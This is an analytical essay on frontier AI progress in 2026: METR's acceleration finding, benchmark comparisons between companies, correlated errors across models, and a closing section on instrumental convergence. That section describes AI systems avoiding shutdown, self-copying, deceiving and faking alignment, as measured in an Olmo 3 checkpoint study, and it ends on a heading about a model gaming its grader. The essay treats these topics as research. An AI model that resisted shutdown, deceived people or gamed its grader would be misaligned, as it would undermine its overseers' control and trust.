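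METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on whether unreleased models are included. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR added the most recent internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. On that reading, progress did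 accelerate, but part of the year's gain was a one-time jump.

METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to cause the acceleration, though compute may still have mattered. This conclusion weakens one explanation Todd had considered in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Mythos's price, about five times as high, suggested an unusually large model.

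METR judged that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Staff said AI mainly assisted researchers and did little research by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

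Such a large gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling overall. Suppose researchers spend 50 hours of a 100-hour project on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other 50 waiting for experiments. With AI, the project takes about 54 hours, which is only 1.8 times as fast. But people find it hard to judge how long they would have taken without help, and METR itself calls the self-reports challenging to interpret.

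The case that AI assistance caused the acceleration is weaker for its start. METR says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's earlier statement that its researchers made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from the AI models then available. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated the overall speed-up from AI at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is just one part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments.

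nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation, that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, at different times, and the industry's best score did not speed up twice. If so, the training method would have had a similar effect at two companies, which is better evidence than a single change at one.

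The dates do not fit this explanation well. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before the break that METR found. For the explanation to hold, the amount of reinforcement learning would have to matter more than when a company first adopted it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes a middle position, that reinforcement learning made progress easier and AI assistance also increased the research effort.

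These explanations lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning gave a one-time gain, Anthropic's pace should stay at its new level or slow as the gain runs out. If better models are making research faster, the pace should keep rising with each generation, unless research runs into another bottleneck. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. One year of scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

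Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but says that publishing the causes could help competitors go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports complaints that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies do give it access to their models.

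Despite the redactions, outsiders can roughly check that Anthropic's index scores rose faster, because Anthropic has published many of them. The claim that AI assistance was the main cause depends much more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR says it could be overstating the acceleration if gains on checkable tasks don't extend to messy ones, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

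### Whether a change of pace depends on the scale

All these comparisons are open to Lewis's objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. Suppose a company's models score 130, 145 and 174 in three successive years. They gain 15 points and then 29, so the pace seems to have almost doubled. But if each point above 145 represents half as much ability as each point below, the gains become 15 and 14.5 and the acceleration disappears, although both scales rank the models in the same order.

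The spacing between models' ECI scores depends on an assumed S-shaped relationship between ability and benchmark scores. Lewis accepts that using another reasonable curve would leave the broad pattern the same. The larger problem is the assumption that all the benchmarks follow the same basic curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Without that assumption, ECI scores reliably show only which model is better.

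An hour is a unit of time, not of ability, so time horizons are a less safe measure than they seem. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. In minutes, that increase is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, though it is only 1.3 doublings. Epoch AI avoids the absurd result in minutes by using the logarithm of the time horizon, but Lewis would say that this choice rests on what seems plausible and not on a measurement of ability.

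New benchmarks may also have changed what the scale measures. Many introduced since 2024 test mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that the new benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. A similar problem could affect METR's suite, where models began to improve faster at about the point they mastered the very short tasks and moved on to longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon might therefore agree because they share a flaw. Lewis doesn't claim to have shown this, since the same data would also fit a real acceleration.

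The best way to handle the problem of unequal steps is to compare companies that crossed the same part of the scale. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI went from 128.3 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 146.8 with o3 in April 2025. Anthropic went from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 146.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI started lower, finished higher and took 11 months rather than 15, so it was faster however the scale is stretched. However, the end points are close enough for measurement error to matter.

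The same reasoning applies to the timing of the breaks. If a quirk of the scale had made OpenAI's progress look faster in 2024, Anthropic's should have appeared to speed up when its models reached the same scores. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, when its models were already well past those scores. If both breaks are real, no single scale can make both companies' progress steady, because stretching the scale to straighten OpenAI's line would put a new bend in Anthropic's.

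This reply doesn't answer the objection about new benchmarks. If the tests increasingly measure skills that one company developed first, that company's scores will start rising faster first, even if its general ability doesn't. A fairer test would give models from before and after 2024 the same varied tasks, including some that a program can't grade and enough hard ones to challenge the newest models. Until someone runs such a test, the case for a faster pace is much stronger for mathematics and programming than for general ability.

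## How companies and countries differ

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up more than a year after OpenAI's, but by November 2026 their best models had reached much the same level. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days later, roughly tied with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

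The two companies' models had scored similarly before. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its own index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the same two models averaged 65% on an earlier round of Epoch AI's work tasks.

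A third company, Google, also led the Artificial Analysis index for a time. Its Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead from Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026), and Fable 5.2 took it back in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That lead depends on how long the models are allowed to think. At one setting below the maximum, the top models all tie at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

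Competition could produce some of this closeness. A company with a weaker model has a reason to hold it back until the model can compete, so public models may look more alike than the research behind them. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out in the same month at the same basic price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

### Equal totals, different strengths

Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares the two models on nine benchmarks, chosen because the test conditions were similar or a third party ran them.

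| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agentic coding | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| AA-Briefcase | Professional work (rating) | 1562 | 1662 |
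| LiveBench | General ability | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Arena WebDev | Building websites (rating) | 1797 | 1762 |

GPT-6 Astra leads on five benchmarks and Fable 5.1 on four. In Burnham's analysis, agentic work set Claude models apart, but it no longer clearly does. The small differences mean little, because the same model's score can vary with the source. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, 3.5 points higher than Journal du Net does, and three of the gaps in the table are smaller than that.

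The larger gaps can close or reverse within months. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Anthropic reports 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's next Fable model scored 73.4% two months later. The invented laboratories North and South followed the same pattern, gaining the same skills in a different order.

A less certain example is ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar interactive environments. Claude Opus 5 easily led it in mid-2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and then OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%. But MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that OpenAI tested its model with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models had no such adapter. So it's unclear how much of the reversal came from the model rather than the adapter.

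Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and passed more than twice as many legal assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* adds that the Agents' Last Exam comparison covers all 122 tasks for Astra but 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

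An outside test is a better guide. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while no other company's model scored above 10.9%. Kan and colleagues nevertheless call Astra bad at software engineering, one of the 11 fields.

Company rules affect these scores too. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety filters that can block work on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowers their totals. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best at biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because its rivals refuse more often. Anthropic sends many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, and lets vetted customers apply for a version with fewer restrictions. Equally capable models from two companies could therefore get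 very different scores on the same biology test.

### The Remote Labor Index

The two companies' models differ on the Remote Labor Index, where Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but their ECI scores were close, at 174 and 169.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created the index to test whether gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning carry over to paid work. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of the result. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent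 scored 2.5%.

The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, about 99 projects to 50, is hard to explain by chance. But a five-point lead on the ECI would be enough to produce it on a benchmark about as steep as ARC-AGI, so Fable 5.2 may simply be a little further along the same path.

Results from Anthropic's models are evidence against this interpretation. The table shows their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and on the Remote Labor Index.

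| Model | Anthropic's capability index | Remote Labor Index | Who reported the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 in general capability and 2 points higher on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 gained almost the same amount over Fable 5.1 in general capability, but 23 points on the Remote Labor Index. No smooth curve of the usual shape fits both steps well, so something more specific than general capability probably improved.

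Visual and design work may plausibly explain the contrast with GPT-6 Astra. The index includes a lot of architecture, 3D modelling and video, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects. Its score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6% to 64.9% in the same release, alongside the jump in chart reading. If that is the explanation, the contrast reflects Anthropic's recent improvements rather than a lasting difference between the companies. One release earlier, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's table also has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which tied with Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

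The test conditions matter a great deal here because they differed between models. For its mid-2026 results, the research organisation behind the index gave most models $50 per project but gave Fable 5 $150, because Fable's higher prices would have cut off too many projects at the lower budget. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that Claude models ran inside Anthropic's coding tool and OpenAI's models inside OpenAI's. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work until it judged the work acceptable or the money ran out, so a larger budget could lead to better work. Anthropic's table doesn't state the budget behind each score or who graded the work.

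The choice of grader alone could more than double a score. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was crude, which a grader could see only by opening the file in the right software.

The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. METR's time horizon depends on models doing worse as tasks get longer, which holds fairly well for software. But across different kinds of work, models may not master tasks in order of how long they take people. For example, a professional can transcribe some music quickly, yet the task can be beyond a model that does hours' worth of human coding in minutes.

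### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

The most striking evidence for convergence comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments. Cleverer methods take fewer steps than checking them all, but under the hypothesis there is a fixed number c greater than 1 such that every method takes at least c^n steps in the worst case.

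The title of Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states the refutation. The notation means the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, going from 100 to 200 variables would multiply the work by about 18. Under the hypothesis, even with c as low as 1.1, it would multiply the work by almost 14,000.

OpenAI released its refutation with a computer-checked proof on 26 October, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. No published solution existed to copy then, so two companies' models had separately become able to solve the same famous problem at about the same time.

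To judge what this shared success shows about the companies' paths, we also need to know how many problems only one of them solved. Suppose both companies try the same 1,000 open problems and each solves 100. If their successes were unrelated, they would have about 10 solutions in common, and any one of those would look like a remarkable coincidence. If their models had identical abilities, they would have all 100 in common. One shared success isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and both companies were more likely to try this problem because it is famous.

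Human mathematicians have also made simultaneous discoveries, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, usually because they could build on the same earlier work. The two AI models were trained on much of the same literature. Comparing the proofs would help, because two models that used the same unusual idea would be more alike than two that found different routes.

### Chinese and open-weight models

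The leading American companies have similar computing power and customers. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and work under different rules, so comparing them with the American companies is a harder test of whether all developers follow the same path.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. More recent figures suggest that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have improved at about the same rate as the frontier. In Ivanov's data, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, while Epoch AI finds that the best score of any model has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At those rates, the gap would barely change from one year to the next.

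The gap may be wider on difficult professional work. Kan and colleagues tested new models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot on GDPx. No company other than OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 10.9%, so the Chinese models got at most slightly more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's score. This gap can't be converted into months, because GDPx only appeared in November 2026. Google was also far behind, so a large gap on this benchmark isn't unique to China.

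To tell whether followers gain abilities in the same order as leaders, researchers need a separate lag for each skill. Even a precise average lag would not show the order. In a hypothetical case, the leader reaches a useful level of coding in month 0 and of mathematics in month 3.

| | Coding lag | Mathematics lag | Follower reaches coding | Follower reaches mathematics | Same order as the leader? |
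|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lags | 7 months | 7 months | Month 7 | Month 10 | Yes |
| Slightly unequal lags | 8 months | 6 months | Month 8 | Month 9 | Yes |
| Very unequal lags | 10 months | 4 months | Month 10 | Month 7 | No |

All three followers are seven months behind on average. A follower gains two skills in a different order from the leader only if its lags on those skills differ by more than the time between the leader gaining one and the other. Followers should therefore repeat the leaders' order, almost however they train, for skills that the leaders gained years apart, such as fluent conversation and long software projects. Skills that the leaders gained within a few months of each other are a better test of whether training affects the order. There is too little evidence on the lags for individual skills to say how often followers reverse the order.

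### Chip limits as a partial natural experiment

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which lets us ask how much the path depends on computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

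If progress depends mainly on computing power, a 14-fold difference in it should matter a great deal. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute would need about a year and a half to match the leader's current model. Epoch AI found an average lag less than half as long.

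One reason may be that the leaders don't put all their computing power into one model. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26 training operations, and Kaplan adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. If Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^26 operations in three days, a site with 7% of its capacity would need about six weeks, which is slow but feasible.

The shortage would hurt research more. In a year, the larger site could complete about 120 runs of that size and the smaller one about eight, so a developer with fewer chips can test far fewer ideas. Kaplan emphasizes better algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need compute to find out which algorithms are better. A chip shortage should therefore slow a country's own discoveries more than its ability to use others' discoveries.

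It could also push Chinese developers towards a different path that puts more work into efficiency. GDPx offers little support for this. When Kan and colleagues plotted scores against cost, OpenAI's models gave the best results for the money at almost every level, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was only narrowly the best value at the lowest cost. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, though, since a company can sell below cost.

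This is only a partial experiment because the restrictions have gaps and China also differs from the United States in its engineers, investors and regulations. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and the size of one Chinese site doesn't determine how much compute a particular company can use. Most importantly, Chinese developers can learn from what American companies release, so a short lag could show that imitation needs little compute rather than that compute hardly matters.

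### Why companies are not independent cases

A shared path across the five companies is weaker evidence for the deep reading than it would be if they were unconnected. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, nearly every developer builds on the transformer that Google researchers published in 2017, and much of the industry trains on overlapping web text with Nvidia chips. The losses of Microsoft's MAI-2 Base closely match those of an OpenAI model, but the two companies are long-standing partners.

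Statisticians have a simple way to allow for such links. If n results each have a correlation of r with the others, their average is only as informative as this many independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If five companies' paths have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, they provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent companies. Nobody knows the true correlation, but even a moderate one would mean that extra companies add little evidence.

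Companies also work towards the same targets. Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode and AutomationBench appear in both Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 and the charts OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra. When a benchmark becomes a standard way to compare products, each company has a reason to improve on it soon after a rival does.

Distillation links developers more directly. A follower that trains on a leader's answers should pick up the leader's skills after a delay, and probably some of its errors. The delay should be short for the subjects the follower copies and longer for others, since the models that Cheng and colleagues distilled on mathematics got much better at mathematics and worse at using tools.

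Outsiders don't know how much distillation happens between companies, but Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. The Fable 5 system card, quoted by a reader in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, mentions safeguards against distillation attempts. It also describes a newer measure that makes Claude less helpful with building frontier language models, partly because customers aren't allowed to use it to develop competing models. Other companies worry that restrictions could go too far. An industry letter described in *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* urges policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful copying of models.

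If safeguards like these worked, they would test whether followers had been taking the same path as a leader on their own. If they had not, their progress should slow or change direction once they lost access to the leader's answers.

### When models make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes can reveal links between models that shared correct answers can't. Two good students who have never met will both get most questions right, but if they give the same wrong answers, they may have used the same textbook.

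*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both models were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
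|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The chance figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. The leaderboard records when developers built one model on top of another, so part of the architecture effect may come from shared training rather than the design itself.

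More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers adjusted for these links. They estimate that on Helm, two models from different companies agree on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

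This fits a common end state, but there are other possible explanations. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a strong model may rule out the implausible ones and choose one that is nearly right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because strong models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. These false errors would make up a larger share of a strong model's total, since it makes fewer real ones.

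Hidden links between companies could also raise agreement between their models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed on Helm. Those questions made up about 22% of the total, so the result doesn't rest on a handful of cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. They are very probably the same model, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence of convergence.

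The similarity extends beyond exam questions. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants in unrelated ways, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the employers used various language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, which any competent judge would notice. But on the CVs that people had also rated, the models' deviations from the human ratings were strongly correlated, and the correlation was stronger between more accurate models.

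## Instrumental reasoning under different training methods

Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that capable systems will also share intermediate goals, which would be more dangerous. A system with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of winning at chess could both benefit from more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off first.

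If the thesis applies directly to language models, instrumental behaviour should become more common as they improve, however companies train them. If the training method matters, equally capable models could behave very differently.

### What the thesis claims and what the theorems prove

Stephen Omohundro set out the idea of instrumental convergence in a 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading formulation in 2012. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's version combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

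Thorstad doesn't think agents will necessarily pursue something just because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

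Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing in 2021. In their model, an agent moves among a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. It follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total reward possible. They defined the agent's power in a state s roughly as the average reward it could go on to earn from there:

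power(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, where a reward function is a rule that gives each state its reward.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and then settle permanently in one of three other states. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in an unknown order, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Once it has shut down, its power is 2.5, the average reward. While it is still running, it can choose the best of three states, so its power is 3.75. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 other states instead of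 three, shutdown would be best in 1% of orders. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments.

Thorstad argues that we can learn little about trained systems from such counts, because developers don't assign rewards at random. A person who helps an old woman across the road could have had values that favoured robbing her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help, but neither fact makes the person likely to harm her. Similarly, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown isn't the probability that training will produce a system that avoids it.

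The count also depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. Suppose shutting down led to a choice of 300 harmless idle states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. An idle state would then be best in about 99% of orders, and the same reasoning would predict that most agents would choose to shut down. Thorstad calls this network of idle states Dreamland. If adding it worked, developers could easily fix shutdown avoidance. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the idle states as one, counting states is a poor guide to what it would do.

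The theorems also describe policies that are optimal for a given reward, which trained models may not follow. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes what developers reward during training from what a model learns to optimise internally, if anything. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, without assumptions about how people design the agents, only a few tendencies are convergent: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

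These objections weaken the theorems as forecasts, but they don't show that trained systems will be safe. Experiments are needed to find out how trained models behave. Thorstad's own evidence about language models is thin. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection to questionnaires applies here, because GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do.

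### Why the training method might matter

There is a simple argument that some training methods create much more pressure towards instrumental behaviour than others. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the text is already written, so the model's predictions don't change what comes next. Training therefore can't reward the model for making later text easier to predict, or for acquiring anything that would help with later predictions.

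In reinforcement learning, the model's early actions affect what happens later. Suppose an agent gets a reward only if a program works at the end of a 200-step task. If attempts that begin by obtaining administrator access succeed twice as often, training will strengthen that first step, even though nobody rewarded it directly. This pressure toward instrumentally useful actions should grow with the share of training that goes to reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks and the range of problems they cover. A short mathematics question creates hardly any such pressure, because gaining computing power or avoiding shutdown wouldn't help a model add up prime numbers.

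Under this argument, pretrained models can still produce instrumental plans, because human writing includes many power-seeking characters and a model can imitate them when a prompt calls for it. Reinforcement learning also need not produce a ruthless agent. Solving mathematics problems rarely conflicts with being honest and helpful, so habits from earlier training may survive. The clearest prediction is that instrumental behaviour should rise when a developer rewards success on long, varied tasks, and should rise less, if at all, when the tasks are short.

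### One model's answers during post-training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as it went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each checkpoint received the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The table shows ten of the checkpoints.

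| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 0.303 |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 0.387 |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% | 0.368 |
| RLVR, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 0.376 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 0.420 |
| RLVR, step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 0.388 |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 0.339 |
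| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 0.287 |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% | 0.255 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 0.224 |

The rate rose mostly during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. RLVR seems to have left it roughly unchanged at first and later lowered it. Alparslan and colleagues describe the rise as continuing into early RLVR, but every checkpoint in the first 450 steps except step 200 scored between 34% and 41%. The peak at step 200 may be chance, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements and the checkpoints on either side scored 34.2% and 38.2%.

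The evidence is stronger for the final fall in instrumental answers than for the rise after DPO. Between SFT and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In the rise after DPO, 18 prompts started producing instrumental answers and eight stopped, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

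The fall is also statistically significant in the paper's own tests, although the paper reports the p-values inconsistently. The abstract gives 0.015 and 0.03, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same two tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. However, the cut-off at 0.5 makes the fall look larger than it was, since the share of instrumental answers fell by half but the average score fell by only a quarter.

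The choice of judge matters too. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the same yes-or-no label to 69% of responses on average. At step 200 they agreed on only 55%, compared with the 50% expected if each judge labelled 46% of responses instrumental at random. At the final checkpoint they agreed on 88%, partly because GPT-4o labelled only 11.8% of responses instrumental. If both judges had labelled responses at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 79%.

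The fall could also come from a limit on response length. Alparslan and colleagues stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model can write far more than that before it answers. Reinforcement learning often makes the reasoning longer. If later checkpoints used all 1,024 tokens to analyse the situation, GPT-4o would not have seen any plan that would have come later and might have scored the response as harmless. But the model probably wrote long responses after SFT too, so the limit may have affected every checkpoint. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the limit. Repeating the test on the SFT and final checkpoints with a much higher limit would show whether this explanation is right.

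The wording of the prompts is a less likely explanation. It stayed the same throughout, so it could matter only if the model's reaction to certain wordings changed. Alparslan and colleagues labelled the prompts by whether they had a harmful tone, served a social good or presented people as an obstacle. These features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Still, some prompts invite the behaviour. In one, the model organises a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked to include steps that people might not immediately notice.

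Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model also gave fewer instrumental answers after RLVR (22.4%) than after SFT (35.5%). Alparslan and colleagues did not test its intermediate checkpoints. They suggest that RLVR narrows a model's behaviour towards solving the task, and that mathematics and code give it little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. This fits the argument about short tasks, but the study included no models trained on long ones. Both models went through SFT and DPO before RLVR, so the results don't show what RLVR would do from a different starting point. The Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning could provide a comparison.

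### How an OpenAI model came to follow its grader

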